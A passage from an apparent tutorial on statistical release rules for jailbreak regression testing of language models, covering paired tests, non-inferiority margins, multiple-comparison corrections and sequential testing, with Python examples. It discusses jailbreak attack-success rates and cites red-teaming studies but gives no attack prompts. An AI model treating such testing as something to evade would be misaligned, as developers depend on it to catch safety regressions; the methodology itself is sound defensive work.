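Suppose half of the variance in the running example came from randomness in the responses. The developer can collect 2,000 responses from each version, and the variance per prompt is the same in all three designs.

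| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2.6 points |
| 200 | 10 | 3.6 points |

Even the last design improves on the original 4.8 points, so repeats are worthwhile when a developer has no more prompts. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their responses usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In such cases, averaging enough responses to each question would more than halve the variance. These were capability tests, and repeats may help less on a set where most attacks always fail.

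In practice new prompts cost money, because someone has to write and check them. The variance for a given budget is lowest when K is about

√[(W₁ + W₂)/D × (cost of a new prompt)/(cost of one response from each version)].

If W₁ + W₂ is twice D and a new prompt costs 50 times as much as a judged pair of responses, the best K is 10.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a similar order of priorities for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. After a pilot with 30 questions, the paper therefore recommends adding the remaining 170 questions first, then varying the wording of the prompt once those run out.

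Extra responses don't have to be spread evenly. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind capability tests, proposes sampling each question a few times and then dividing the remaining responses in proportion to how much each question's results varied. If 16 attacks succeed half the time and 184 never do, nearly all further responses go to those 16. The method is risky when successes are rare, because an attack that succeeds 4% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all of its first five attempts. Its results then show no variation, so it gets no more responses. Giving every prompt a minimum number of second-round responses would reduce this problem.

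### Harder prompts

Stronger attacks raise the attack success rate against both versions, which can make a regression much easier to detect. Suppose the update multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.09 for every attack, as a rise from 4% to 8% does. An unpaired test needs about 550 prompts per version to detect that rise. With an old rate of 20%, the new rate would be 34%, and the test would need about 150 prompts per version. With an old rate of 50%, it would need about 120. The advantage mostly disappears when nearly every attack already works. With an old rate of 90%, the test would need about 440.

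Harder prompts help only if they make the rise larger in percentage points. If the old rate is 20% and the rise is still 4 points, the test needs 1,680 prompts per version, three times as many as before. The developer can check whether harder prompts make the rise larger by trying them on two earlier versions known to differ in safety.

The method of selecting hard prompts also matters. Keeping only the prompts that succeeded against the old version would make a regression impossible to see, since they all already work. In the running example, ten of the 16 successes against the new version came from prompts that had failed against the old one. A better method is to select prompts by how well they work on other models.

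The main drawback of using only hard prompts is that they are less realistic. The attack success rate on elaborate jailbreaks can't be used to estimate the rate on the simpler attacks that most people might try. An update could also weaken refusals of plain requests without changing the results on elaborate jailbreaks, and the test would miss it.

Benchmark prompts differ greatly from typical user messages. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure that.

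Allowing several attempts at each prompt also raises the baseline while keeping the prompts realistic. If every prompt's chance of success per attempt rose from 4% to 8%, the share of prompts with at least one success in ten attempts would rise from 34% to 57%. An unpaired test would then need about 70 prompts and 700 responses per version, compared with 550 of each when every prompt is tried once. Repeated attempts don't help if each attack either always works or never does, and false positives from the judge accumulate over the ten attempts.

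A developer with enough budget can run two prompt sets, a hard one to detect changes and a realistic one to estimate the attack success rate that users and attackers are likely to encounter. The developer should choose which set to base the release decision on before seeing the results.

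## Setting a release rule

A release rule turns test results into a decision to release the new version, block it or test further. The developer fixes it before testing, because the same results can lead to opposite decisions under different rules. Four kinds are common. Here each allows for a rise of about 2 percentage points over the old version's 4%:

- **Fixed threshold:** block if the measured rate rises by 2 points or more.
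- **Significance:** block if the new version is significantly worse on the mid-p McNemar test.
- **Margin:** release only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the rise is below 2 points.
- **Ceiling:** release only if the upper end of the new version's own 95% interval is below 6%.

In the running example, all four rules block the new version. The measured rise is 4 points, the mid-p value is 0.022, the simple paired interval for the rise reaches 7.3 points, and the new version's own interval reaches 12.6%.

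### Who bears the burden of proof

Now suppose that 9 attacks succeed against the new version instead of 16. Two attacks that worked on the old version now fail, and three others now succeed. The measured rise is half a percentage point and the exact McNemar test gives p = 1, so the new version passes both the fixed-threshold rule and the significance rule.

The margin rule blocks the release because the simple paired interval runs from −1.7 to 2.7 points, so the data are compatible with a rise of more than 2 points. The ceiling rule also blocks it, because the Wilson interval for 9 of 200 reaches 8.3%.

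The significance rule lets the developer release unless the data show a regression, while the margin rule requires the data to rule out a rise as large as the margin. If the test were five times as large, with 40 and 45 successes instead of 8 and 9 and the same proportions of changed prompts, the interval would reach only 1.5 points and the version would pass.

The margin rule comes from drug trials, where it is called a non-inferiority test. A standard account is the US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016). The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by the margin or more. Researchers reject it if the upper end of the 95% interval for the loss of effect is below the margin. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes this as the reverse of an ordinary trial, whose null hypothesis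 is that the two treatments are the same.

A new version can show a statistically significant rise in attack success rate and still pass a margin test. Suppose that on 5,000 prompts, 75 attacks succeed only against the new version and 40 only against the old one. The confidence interval for the rise is 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. The rate has almost certainly risen, but by less than the margin the developer agreed to tolerate.

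### Error rates of the four rules

The next table gives the chance of each kind of mistake when the old version's true rate is 4%. As in the running example, we assume that a quarter of the attacks that worked on the old version fail against the new one. If the overall rate is unchanged, 1% of prompts succeed only against the old version and 1% only against the new one.

| Rule | 200 prompts: unchanged version blocked | 200: 2-point rise released | 200: 4-point rise released | 1,000 prompts: unchanged version blocked | 1,000: 2-point rise released | 1,000: 4-point rise released |
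|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 4% | 44% | 9% | under 0.1% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Significance | 1% | 75% | 34% | 2% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Margin | 42% | 5% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Ceiling | 81% | 2% | 0.1% | 19% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A small test makes the significance rule lenient and the margin rule strict. With 200 prompts, the significance rule allows the release of three-quarters of versions that are 2 points worse, and the margin rule blocks 42% of versions that are no worse. Developers can therefore get more versions released under the significance rule by testing less, whereas the margin rule gives them a reason to test more.

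The fixed threshold looks good in the first column only because so few prompts changed outcome. If each version were tested on its own 200 prompts, or if responses were so random that pairing didn't help, the threshold would block about 18% of unchanged versions. Adding prompts reduces these false alarms, but a true rise equal to the threshold still goes undetected about half the time, however large the test.

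Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, found similar error rates in simulations of a system that answers questions from company documents. Their simple rule blocked a new version if its measured pass rate fell by more than 3 points. It blocked 18% of unchanged versions when the test set had 200 cases and 40% when it had 20. It also released 29% to 42% of versions whose true pass rate had fallen by 5 points.

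The ceiling rule is the strictest in the table because it doesn't use the old version's results, so it gains nothing from pairing. It suits an absolute claim, such as a promise to a customer. It must use the upper end of the interval, since the true rate could still be above the ceiling when the measured rate is below it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) gives an example in which 30 of 6,000 released answers are wrong. The measured error rate of 0.5% meets a limit of 0.6%, but the Wilson interval reaches 0.71%. The paper includes a warning that sampling uncertainty still matters.

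*NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design scientific instruments, uses the Clopper-Pearson upper limit to decide whether any single fixed answer could pass more than 20% of the tasks in a family. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, one defence allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios. The upper limit on its rate of unsafe actions was 1.58%, so it would pass a 2% ceiling but not a 1% one.

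A 95% interval should fall wholly below the true rise only 2.5% of the time. The table shows 5% for the margin rule because the simple paired interval is too short when few prompts change result. Newcombe's paired interval is safer for a margin rule, but it makes 200 prompts look even less adequate. With 8 against 9 successes, its upper limit is 3.5 points. Even if the same 8 attacks succeeded against both versions and no result changed, the upper limit would be almost exactly 2 points.

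### Allowing a third outcome

A release rule may block a safe version because the test was too small, so it helps to distinguish that case from a real regression. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) does this for updates to classifiers. An update is safe if the interval's upper end is below the tolerance, and a regression if the lower end is above zero. Otherwise, testing continues.

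Balachandran also reduces labelling by having people label only the inputs on which the two models disagree, since the others can't affect the difference. In replayed audits of 785 pairs of models, the method detected 98.6% of regressions and raised no false alarms. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. The method's guarantees don't cover open-ended text scored by a judge, which most attack tests produce.

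The three-way decision is still useful for attack tests. This code applies it with Newcombe's interval:

```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import binomtest

def rise_interval(both, only_old, only_new, neither):
    """Newcombe's 95% interval for a rise measured on the same prompts."""
    n = both + only_old + only_new + neither
    old, new = both + only_old, both + only_new
    old_low, old_high = binomtest(old, n).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
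    new_low, new_high = binomtest(new, n).proportion_ci(method="wilson")

    # Correlation between the two versions' results.
    shared = both * neither - only_old * only_new
    if shared > 0:
        shared = max(shared - n / 2, 0)
    spread = sqrt(old * (n - old) * new * (n - new))
    phi = shared / spread if spread else 0

    def distance(a, b):
        return sqrt(a * a + b * b - 2 * phi * a * b)

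    rise = (new - old) / n
    return (rise - distance(new / n - new_low, old_high - old / n),
            rise + distance(new_high - new / n, old / n - old_low))

def decide(interval, margin=0.02):
    low, high = interval
    if high < margin:
        return "release"
    if low > 0:
        return "block"
    return "test further"

print(decide(rise_interval(6, 2, 10, 182)))  # 8 against 16: block
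print(decide(rise_interval(6, 2, 3, 189)))   # 8 against 9: test further
```

"Test further" means the developer holds the version back until results from more prompts settle the question. The developer must plan the extra round in advance, because a second look at the results changes the error rates.

### Weighing delay against harm

Which mistakes to accept depends on their costs. Suppose one update in ten raises the attack success rate by 4 points and the other nine change nothing. The expected cost of a rule is then

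If a new version has a 10% chance of being bad and a 90% chance of being unchanged, the expected loss under a release rule is 0.1 × (chance of releasing the bad version) × (loss from harm) + 0.9 × (chance of blocking an unchanged one) × (loss from delay).

The next table gives this cost per update for a test with 200 prompts, counting one needless delay as 1.

| Rule | Harm costs the same as a delay | Harm costs 10 times as much | Harm costs 100 times as much |
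|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Significance | 0.04 | 0.35 | 3.4 |
| Margin | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

If a bad release is only ten times as harmful as a delay, the crude fixed threshold does best. The margin rule does better once a bad release is about 40 times as harmful. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a developer who expects fewer regressions should tolerate a higher risk of missing one. A larger test matters more here than the choice of rule. With 1,000 prompts and a bad release 100 times as harmful as a delay, the margin rule's expected loss falls from 0.40 to about 0.01.

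Mistakes also do more damage for some kinds of harm than for others, so one rule rarely suits every category. For mild harms, such as insults, a developer might accept a 90% interval, whose upper end falls below the true rate 5% of the time. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses a 90% interval to judge whether a manipulation of an agent's search results makes no practical difference. The whole interval must lie within 5 points of zero, a limit the researchers set before the main runs. For help with serious crimes, a 99% interval and a much smaller margin make more sense.

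### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest rise in attack success rate that the developer would knowingly accept. The developer can find it by working backwards from the number of additional harmful responses. If a system receives 25,000 attacks of some kind every day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 500 more harmful responses a day. With 25 attacks a day, it allows up to one more every two days. Whether either number is acceptable depends on what the responses help people do.

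When the starting rate is low, the developer should also check the margin as a ratio, since a rise of 2 percentage points from 0.5% makes the rate five times as high.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. If 2% of prompts give different results between two equally safe versions, the test needs about 390 prompts to pass the new version 80% of the time with a 2-point margin, about 1,570 with a 1-point margin and about 6,280 with a half-point margin. With only 200 prompts, the smallest margin that achieves the same pass rate is about 2.8 points.

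This tempts teams to widen the margin until they can afford the test. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes the same worry about drug trials, where researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of huge studies. The European Medicines Agency therefore wants the trial plan to state the margin and justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds. The agency says no single rule can cover every clinical situation.

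The FDA's method for deciding how much worse a new drug may be than an existing one is useful for attack tests, but the margins used for drugs are unsuitable. The FDA distinguishes M1, the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo, from M2, the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. Researchers often choose M2 to preserve at least half of the effect. Suppose a model without safety training gave harmful responses to 60% of attacks, and the old version cut this to 4%. Preserving half of that reduction would allow the new version's rate to reach 32%, which no developer should call a small regression. The guidance also covers only the effectiveness of drugs and explicitly excludes using these trials to evaluate their safety.

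### Careless tests that pass

A badly run test usually makes a difference harder to find, which helps the new version pass under a margin rule. Schumi and Wittes make this point about clinical trials. In their extreme example, faulty randomisation gives both groups the same mix of treatments, so the groups look alike and the new drug appears non-inferior whatever its real effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

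The equivalent for a language model could be a routing mistake that sends half of the new version's requests to the old one. A true rise of 4 points would then look like a rise of 2 points. A judge that catches only half of the harmful responses would also halve the measured rise.

Weak attacks can also hide a regression. If nothing in the prompt set can break either version, the rates will be equal and the new version will pass, even if stronger attacks would succeed against it more often. The FDA calls a trial's ability to show a real difference its assay sensitivity. In an attack test, the developer can check this by including a third version with deliberately weakened safeguards. If the test doesn't show that version to be worse, a pass is little evidence that the new version hasn't regressed.

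### Small rises over many releases

A margin rule allows small rises, and these can add up. On 1,000 prompts, a version with a true rise of half a percentage point passes a 2-point margin about 84% of the time. Eight such updates in a row would raise the attack success rate from 4% to 8%, even if the developer compared each version with the one before.

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for a gradual decline in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last, until the accepted treatment may be no better than a placebo. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated this decline in medical software that its makers keep updating. Bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without a guaranteed error rate, while two policies with such a guarantee kept it under control.

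If each version is compared only with the previous one, the attack success rate can keep rising even when every verdict is correct. A correct "safe" verdict allows a rise of up to the tolerance, so ten of them with a tolerance of 2 points could allow a total rise of almost 20 points. Balachandran divides a fixed error budget among all future updates, so that with high probability no verdict is ever wrong, and argues that this rules out bio-creep (gradual worsening over successive updates), but it does not prevent these allowed rises from adding up.

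The remedy is to compare every new version with the same reference version. In the example above, the fourth update would be 2 points worse than the reference and would pass the margin rule only about 3% of the time. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled data for the comparison drug, instead of only on a later trial against another drug.

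The developer should keep the reference version runnable, or at least save its responses. If a later version is clearly safer, it should become the new reference. Otherwise, the developer could lose that improvement without breaking the rule. Moving the reference to a less safe version should require an explicit decision that the extra risk is acceptable.

### Zero-tolerance rules

For the most severe harms, many developers would allow no margin and block a version after a single successful attack. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes such a rule for business agents. The tester runs each case three to five times, and a case passes only if every run passes. Every case that tests a safety rule must pass. Song argues that one prohibited action in five runs would still be a breach in real use.

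In Song's illustration, which uses invented numbers, a prompt change raises the overall pass rate from 91% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes personal data in 3 of 20 test cases. The rule blocks the change, whereas a rule based on the overall score would have allowed it.

Such a rule can miss failures. If all 20 cases pass, the share of similar cases that would fail at least once in five runs could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. If every response independently had a 1% chance of failing, 37% of tests with 20 cases and five runs each would show no failures. Song accepts that a small test set makes a 95% quality threshold "directional rather than precise" but says that the safety threshold remains absolute. Even with an absolute threshold, the number of cases limits how strong the evidence from a pass can be.

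A zero-tolerance rule is also more likely to block a version the more prompts it is tested on. If the true attack success rate is 0.1%, the rule blocks the version 2% of the time with 20 prompts and 63% of the time with 1,000. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 has the same effect, even if every response is harmless.

I think zero tolerance is still right for harms that a single successful attack could cause. The rule should also set a minimum number of prompts, so that a developer can't pass by testing less, and require a person to confirm each success before it blocks a release. A confirmed success then leads to a fix and a new test.

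### Do hard prompts measure real harm?

A possible objection to all these rules is that the attack success rate on a set of hard prompts doesn't measure harm in use. A version could fail a 2-point margin without causing more harm, for example if the production filters stop every attack that now succeeds.

The objection is strongest against the ceiling rule. A ceiling of 6% on deliberately hard prompts doesn't correspond to any particular level of real risk, and the developer could meet it by choosing easier prompts. Test sets often contain extra critical cases, so Zeloni and colleagues let users weight each category by its share of real traffic or its importance to the business.

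Weights based on past traffic can quickly become outdated, because attackers switch to whatever works. A weakness that nobody exploits on the day of release can be widely exploited within a week. They would also give almost no weight to rare attacks, even those with catastrophic results.

The objection is weaker against comparisons between versions. If a fixed set of attacks works more often than before, the safeguards against those attacks have weakened, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet, and that is a good reason to investigate before release. A margin on hard prompts therefore works best as a warning level, and a ceiling should apply to a realistic prompt set tested with the production filters on.

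A release rule for attacks also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* argues that thresholds should reflect both tolerated harm and useful service, and that developers should not choose them after the evaluation to make a policy look successful.

### Release gates described in 2026

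Several 2026 papers describe automatic release gates, and most compare a measured rate with a fixed number. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports on 38 test runs of a marketing assistant over four weeks. To pass, a build needed a safety pass rate of at least 95% and had to meet targets for speed, task success and other qualities. If any measure fell below 70% of its target, the gate rejected the build outright.

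The gate passed 36 runs and rejected two, both because the assistant cited sources in only half of the cases that needed them. The safety pass rate was between 96% and 100% in every run, and removing the safety requirement would not have changed any decision. The study therefore can't show whether the gate would catch a safety regression.

The runs also had too few tests to support the 95% threshold. Each had between 13 and 133 tests, and only some of those concerned safety. Even if all 133 tests in the largest run had concerned safety, a pass rate of 97% would mean 4 failures, and the Wilson interval for the failure rate would reach 7.5%. A run of 13 tests without a failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 21%. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes at least 59 tests without a failure. Maiorano suggests a threshold of 99% for healthcare, which would take 299 tests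 without a failure.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a different gate on two sets of 60 customer-support tickets. Removing the prompt's key safety constraints cut the share of responses that followed policy by 97 percentage points on one set and 93 on the other, and the gate blocked both versions. A drop that large would be obvious with ten tickets. With 60, each ticket accounts for 1.7 points, so the gate can't measure a change of a point or two.

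*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a release gate for companies that depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. The example thresholds for a coding assistant are a 95% pass rate on database code, 100% correct formatting and no security violations. The trial used 25 prompts in three categories and ran each prompt three to five times. It found real changes between versions of Anthropic's Claude, such as models that stopped following formatting instructions. But even with no violations, 25 prompts would leave an upper confidence limit of 11% on the violation rate, and a category of eight prompts would leave 31%. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, without statistical calibration.

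Zeloni and colleagues build uncertainty into the decision. Their gate calculates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points below the old one's. It blocks the version if that probability is at least 80%, and in its stricter setting sends it to a person if the probability is at least 40%. The simulations with 200 cases gave these results:

| True change in pass rate | Released by the 3-point threshold | Released by the stricter gate |
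|---|---|---|
| 5-point fall | 29% | 22% |
| No change | 82% | 76% |
| 5-point rise | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The stricter gate releases slightly fewer bad versions and holds back more unchanged ones. With a review level of 50% instead of 40%, the gate sometimes released more bad versions than the simple threshold did, so the improvement comes more from the lower review level than from the probability calculation. The gate is still far more lenient than a standard margin rule, which would release a version only if the probability of a fall of more than 3 points were below about 2.5%. With 200 unpaired cases, that rule would block about 86% of unchanged versions, so the test is too small for a 3-point margin.

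*SAGE* (2026) describes a stricter design in which a model stays offline unless an upper bound on its risk is within the limit for every type of harm. Independent security and safety approvers must also sign off, and any material change to the model cancels the approval.

The strictest rule requires proof that an update is better. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested such a rule on conventional prediction models, including clinical ones. The rule chooses an update using one part of the data, tests it on another, and accepts it only if the lower end of the interval for the gain is above a minimum. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that looked better on validation data showed no improvement on new data. Among updates with a measured gain of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. The rule cut the share of false improvements among accepted updates to 1.7%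 or less.

A developer could apply the same rule to a patch meant to lower the attack success rate. But for an ordinary update meant to improve something else, such as coding, the rule would block nearly every version that is only as safe as the last one.

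## Testing many categories and many checkpoints

The release rules above apply to one comparison, but developers usually make many. They break attacks down by type of harm, test every checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) and rerun tests that gave unclear results. If a developer tests eight independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^8 = 34%. With twenty categories it is 64%. If the developer tests an unchanged model every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

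These figures assume that each test has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. The exact McNemar test has a lower rate in small categories. False alarms in related categories also tend to occur together, which makes it more likely that there are none at all.

### Three corrections

Suppose the eight categories give the p-values below, from smallest to largest. Each correction compares them with a different set of limits.

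| Category | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Drugs | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Privacy | 0.021 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Harassment | 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Weapons | 0.18 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Self-harm | 0.46 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
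| Extremism | 0.77 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Categories flagged** | 5 without correction | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is no more than 5% even if the categories are related.

Holm gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer categories. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Malware is flagged because fraud was flagged first, leaving seven tests to share the 5%. The result for one category can therefore depend on the others. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests seven candidate rules against a 2.5% error tolerance. One rule with p = 0.040 passes under Holm, because the other six have already passed, but fails Bonferroni's limit of 0.007.

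Benjamini-Hochberg instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories. The developer finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, here privacy at 0.021, and flags that category and every one above it. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses this method to screen many sets of a language model's preferences for coherence. The 5% is an average over repeated use, so all the alarms in a particular list could still be false. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a suitable way.

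Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for confidence intervals when there are fewer than 100 items. With eight intervals, the correction raises the confidence level of each from 95% to 99.4%, which makes an interval based on the normal approximation about 39% wider.

### What a correction costs

In the exact McNemar test, a rise is significant if at least six prompts turn harmful and none are fixed. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests raises that minimum to nine. If the developer divides 200 prompts equally among eight categories, each has 25, so the smallest rise that can be significant is 24 percentage points without the correction and 36 with it.

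In larger categories, keeping 80% power takes about 63% more prompts. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number by 2.11. Without extra prompts, the power of a test falls from 80% for one category to 53% when the correction covers eight categories and 41% when it covers twenty. Adding harmless categories therefore makes a regression in a dangerous category harder to detect.

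This is a good reason not to correct when a missed regression does far more harm than a false alarm. But uncorrected tests can produce false alarms, which waste time and lead staff to ignore later alarms. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of the 16 main tests were significant without correction and six after the Holm correction. The test that lost significance was a negative control, where the effect should be absent, so its uncorrected result was suspicious.

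Whether a result is significant can also depend on which tests are corrected together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tries three groupings of its tests, and one result is significant under a narrow grouping but not under the widest. The paper adopts the narrow one, arguing that robustness checks and repeated tests should not make the correction for its main claims stricter. That is reasonable, but a developer who picks the grouping after seeing the results can choose whether a result counts as significant. Tests left out of the published results still count. *evalci* (2026) highlights eight comparisons between nine models but corrects for all 36 pairs it tested.

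A better compromise is to run a second test on fresh prompts when an uncorrected test raises an alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the chance of two false alarms in a given category is 0.25%, and the chance of this happening in at least one of eight categories is about 2%. The two tests together have 64% power, compared with 53% for a single Bonferroni test. Only the flagged categories need more prompts, and an unchanged version would have an average of 0.4 flagged categories. For a few severe categories named in advance, the developer can hold the release after the first alarm.

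If a margin rule requires a version to pass the margin test in every category, a version with a regression in one category must still pass that category's test, so testing more categories doesn't make a bad release more likely. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, applies this principle to sequential tests and concludes that the developer need not divide the error rate. However, testing more categories makes a safe version more likely to fail. If a safe version has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 43% chance of passing all eight.

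### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model instead assumes that the categories' true rates come from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the results and moves each category's estimate towards the overall average. The estimates for categories with few prompts move furthest.

Suppose the new version's 16 successes fall 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 across eight categories of 25 prompts. The variance of these counts is 2.3, only a little above the 1.8 expected if every category had the same 8% rate. Matching that variance with a Beta distribution gives roughly Beta(8, 92), which counts as much as 100 extra prompts with 8 successes. The estimate for the worst category is then

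(5 + 8)/(25 + 100) = 10.4%,

instead of 20%. The estimate for the category with no successes rises from 0% to 6.4%. If the counts had varied more, the fitted distribution would have been wider and the estimates would have moved less.

The interval for the worst category also shrinks, from 8.9%–39.1% (Wilson) to about 6%–16%. Part of that gain is illusory, because the calculation treats the Beta(8, 92) prior as known when it was estimated from only eight categories. A full Bayesian model would include the uncertainty in the prior.

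Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that partial pooling can make the usual corrections unnecessary. It makes extreme estimates less extreme, whereas classical corrections only widen the intervals around them. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019) disputes the general claim, finding that these models "are not immune to issues of multiplicity", and proposes a check for individual analyses.

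For safety tests, the larger worry is a regression confined to one category. If the worst category's true rate were 20%, the pooled estimate would hide about half of it. Pooling makes sense only for categories the developer would have expected to behave alike before seeing the results. A study of novices doing laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), fitted models with and without pooling across its five tasks and used cross-validation to choose between its participant-level models. A developer can likewise publish the separate category rates next to the pooled ones and judge the most severe categories on their own results.

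### Seven models, 21 tests

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven open models on the same 250 attack prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 17.2% for Llama 3 8B to 62.0% for Mistral 7B. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of models and found 14 significant differences. They did not correct for multiple comparisons because they considered the study exploratory.

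An unpaired test on the published rates finds the same 14 significant differences. Bonferroni and Holm each keep nine, including all six comparisons with Mistral 7B. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps 13, dropping only the difference between Gemma 2 9B, at 26.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 18.4% (p = 0.04). Mistral's poor result therefore withstands this objection, but the order of the other models is much less certain. A paired test might separate more of them, but it would need the results for each prompt.

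The choice of judge affects this result more than the correction does. An earlier rule-based judge gave Llama 3 8B a rate of 16.8% and Llama 3.1 8B a rate of 40.8%, a gap of nearly six standard errors that would remain significant after any of these corrections. The language-model judge that replaced it gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule-based judge had missed refusals that contained curly apostrophes, 49 of them from Llama 3.1. Niloy and Rahaman report the error themselves and warn that nobody has yet validated the new judge against human labels.

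### Testing again until the answer changes

Rerunning a failed test gives a bad version another chance to pass. Under the significance rule from the previous section, a version with a 4-point rise passes a 200-prompt test 34% of the time. If the developer allows three attempts, each with fresh prompts, and accepts any pass, the chance increases to 71%. The margin rule does better, but with three attempts the chance of releasing a version with a 2-point rise still increases from 5% to 14%.

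Adding prompts until a difference becomes significant causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe versions after every 200 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops if p is below 0.05. This simulation uses the normal approximation:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
batches = rng.standard_normal((200_000, 5))
looks = np.arange(1, 6)
z = np.abs(batches.cumsum(axis=1) / np.sqrt(looks))

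for limit in (1.96, 2.41):
    print(limit, (z > limit).any(axis=1).mean())

# 1.96: about 0.14
# 2.41: about 0.05
```

The false-alarm rate is 14% instead of 5%. With ten looks it would be 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

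The simplest remedy is to plan a second stage with fresh prompts and split the error rate between the two stages. Under a margin rule, a bad version could have a 2.5% chance of passing at each stage, for a total of at most 5%. The developer must analyze the second stage using only its own prompts, unless they have calculated limits for the combined results.

Group-sequential tests, which come from clinical trials, provide such limits for a planned number of looks. Pocock's method uses the same limit at every look. For five looks, it is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, which restores the 5% rate in the simulation. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 by the fifth look, so it stops early only for very large differences. To keep 80% power, the developer must be ready to collect more prompts than a single-look test needs, about 23% more with Pocock's method or 3% more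 with O'Brien-Fleming. Both methods rely on the normal approximation here, which is poor in early batches when attacks rarely succeed.

### A test for any stopping time

Some tests stay valid even if the developer checks after every prompt and stops whenever they like. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. To test the hypothesis that the attack success rate is at most 5%:

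1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Choose a higher rate to bet on, such as 10%.
3. After each success, multiply the stake by 0.10/0.05 = 2.
4. After each failure, multiply it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947.
5. Reject the hypothesis if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bets are fair. At lower rates they lose money on average. In both cases, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible without a favourable bet. This result is called Ville's inequality, and statisticians call a stake with this property an e-process.

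The new version's 16 successes in 200 give 2^16 × 0.947^184, or about 3.1, well short of the 20 needed to reject. If the true rate were 8%, the test would need almost 600 prompts on average to reject. At 10% it would need about 160, and at 20% about 35.

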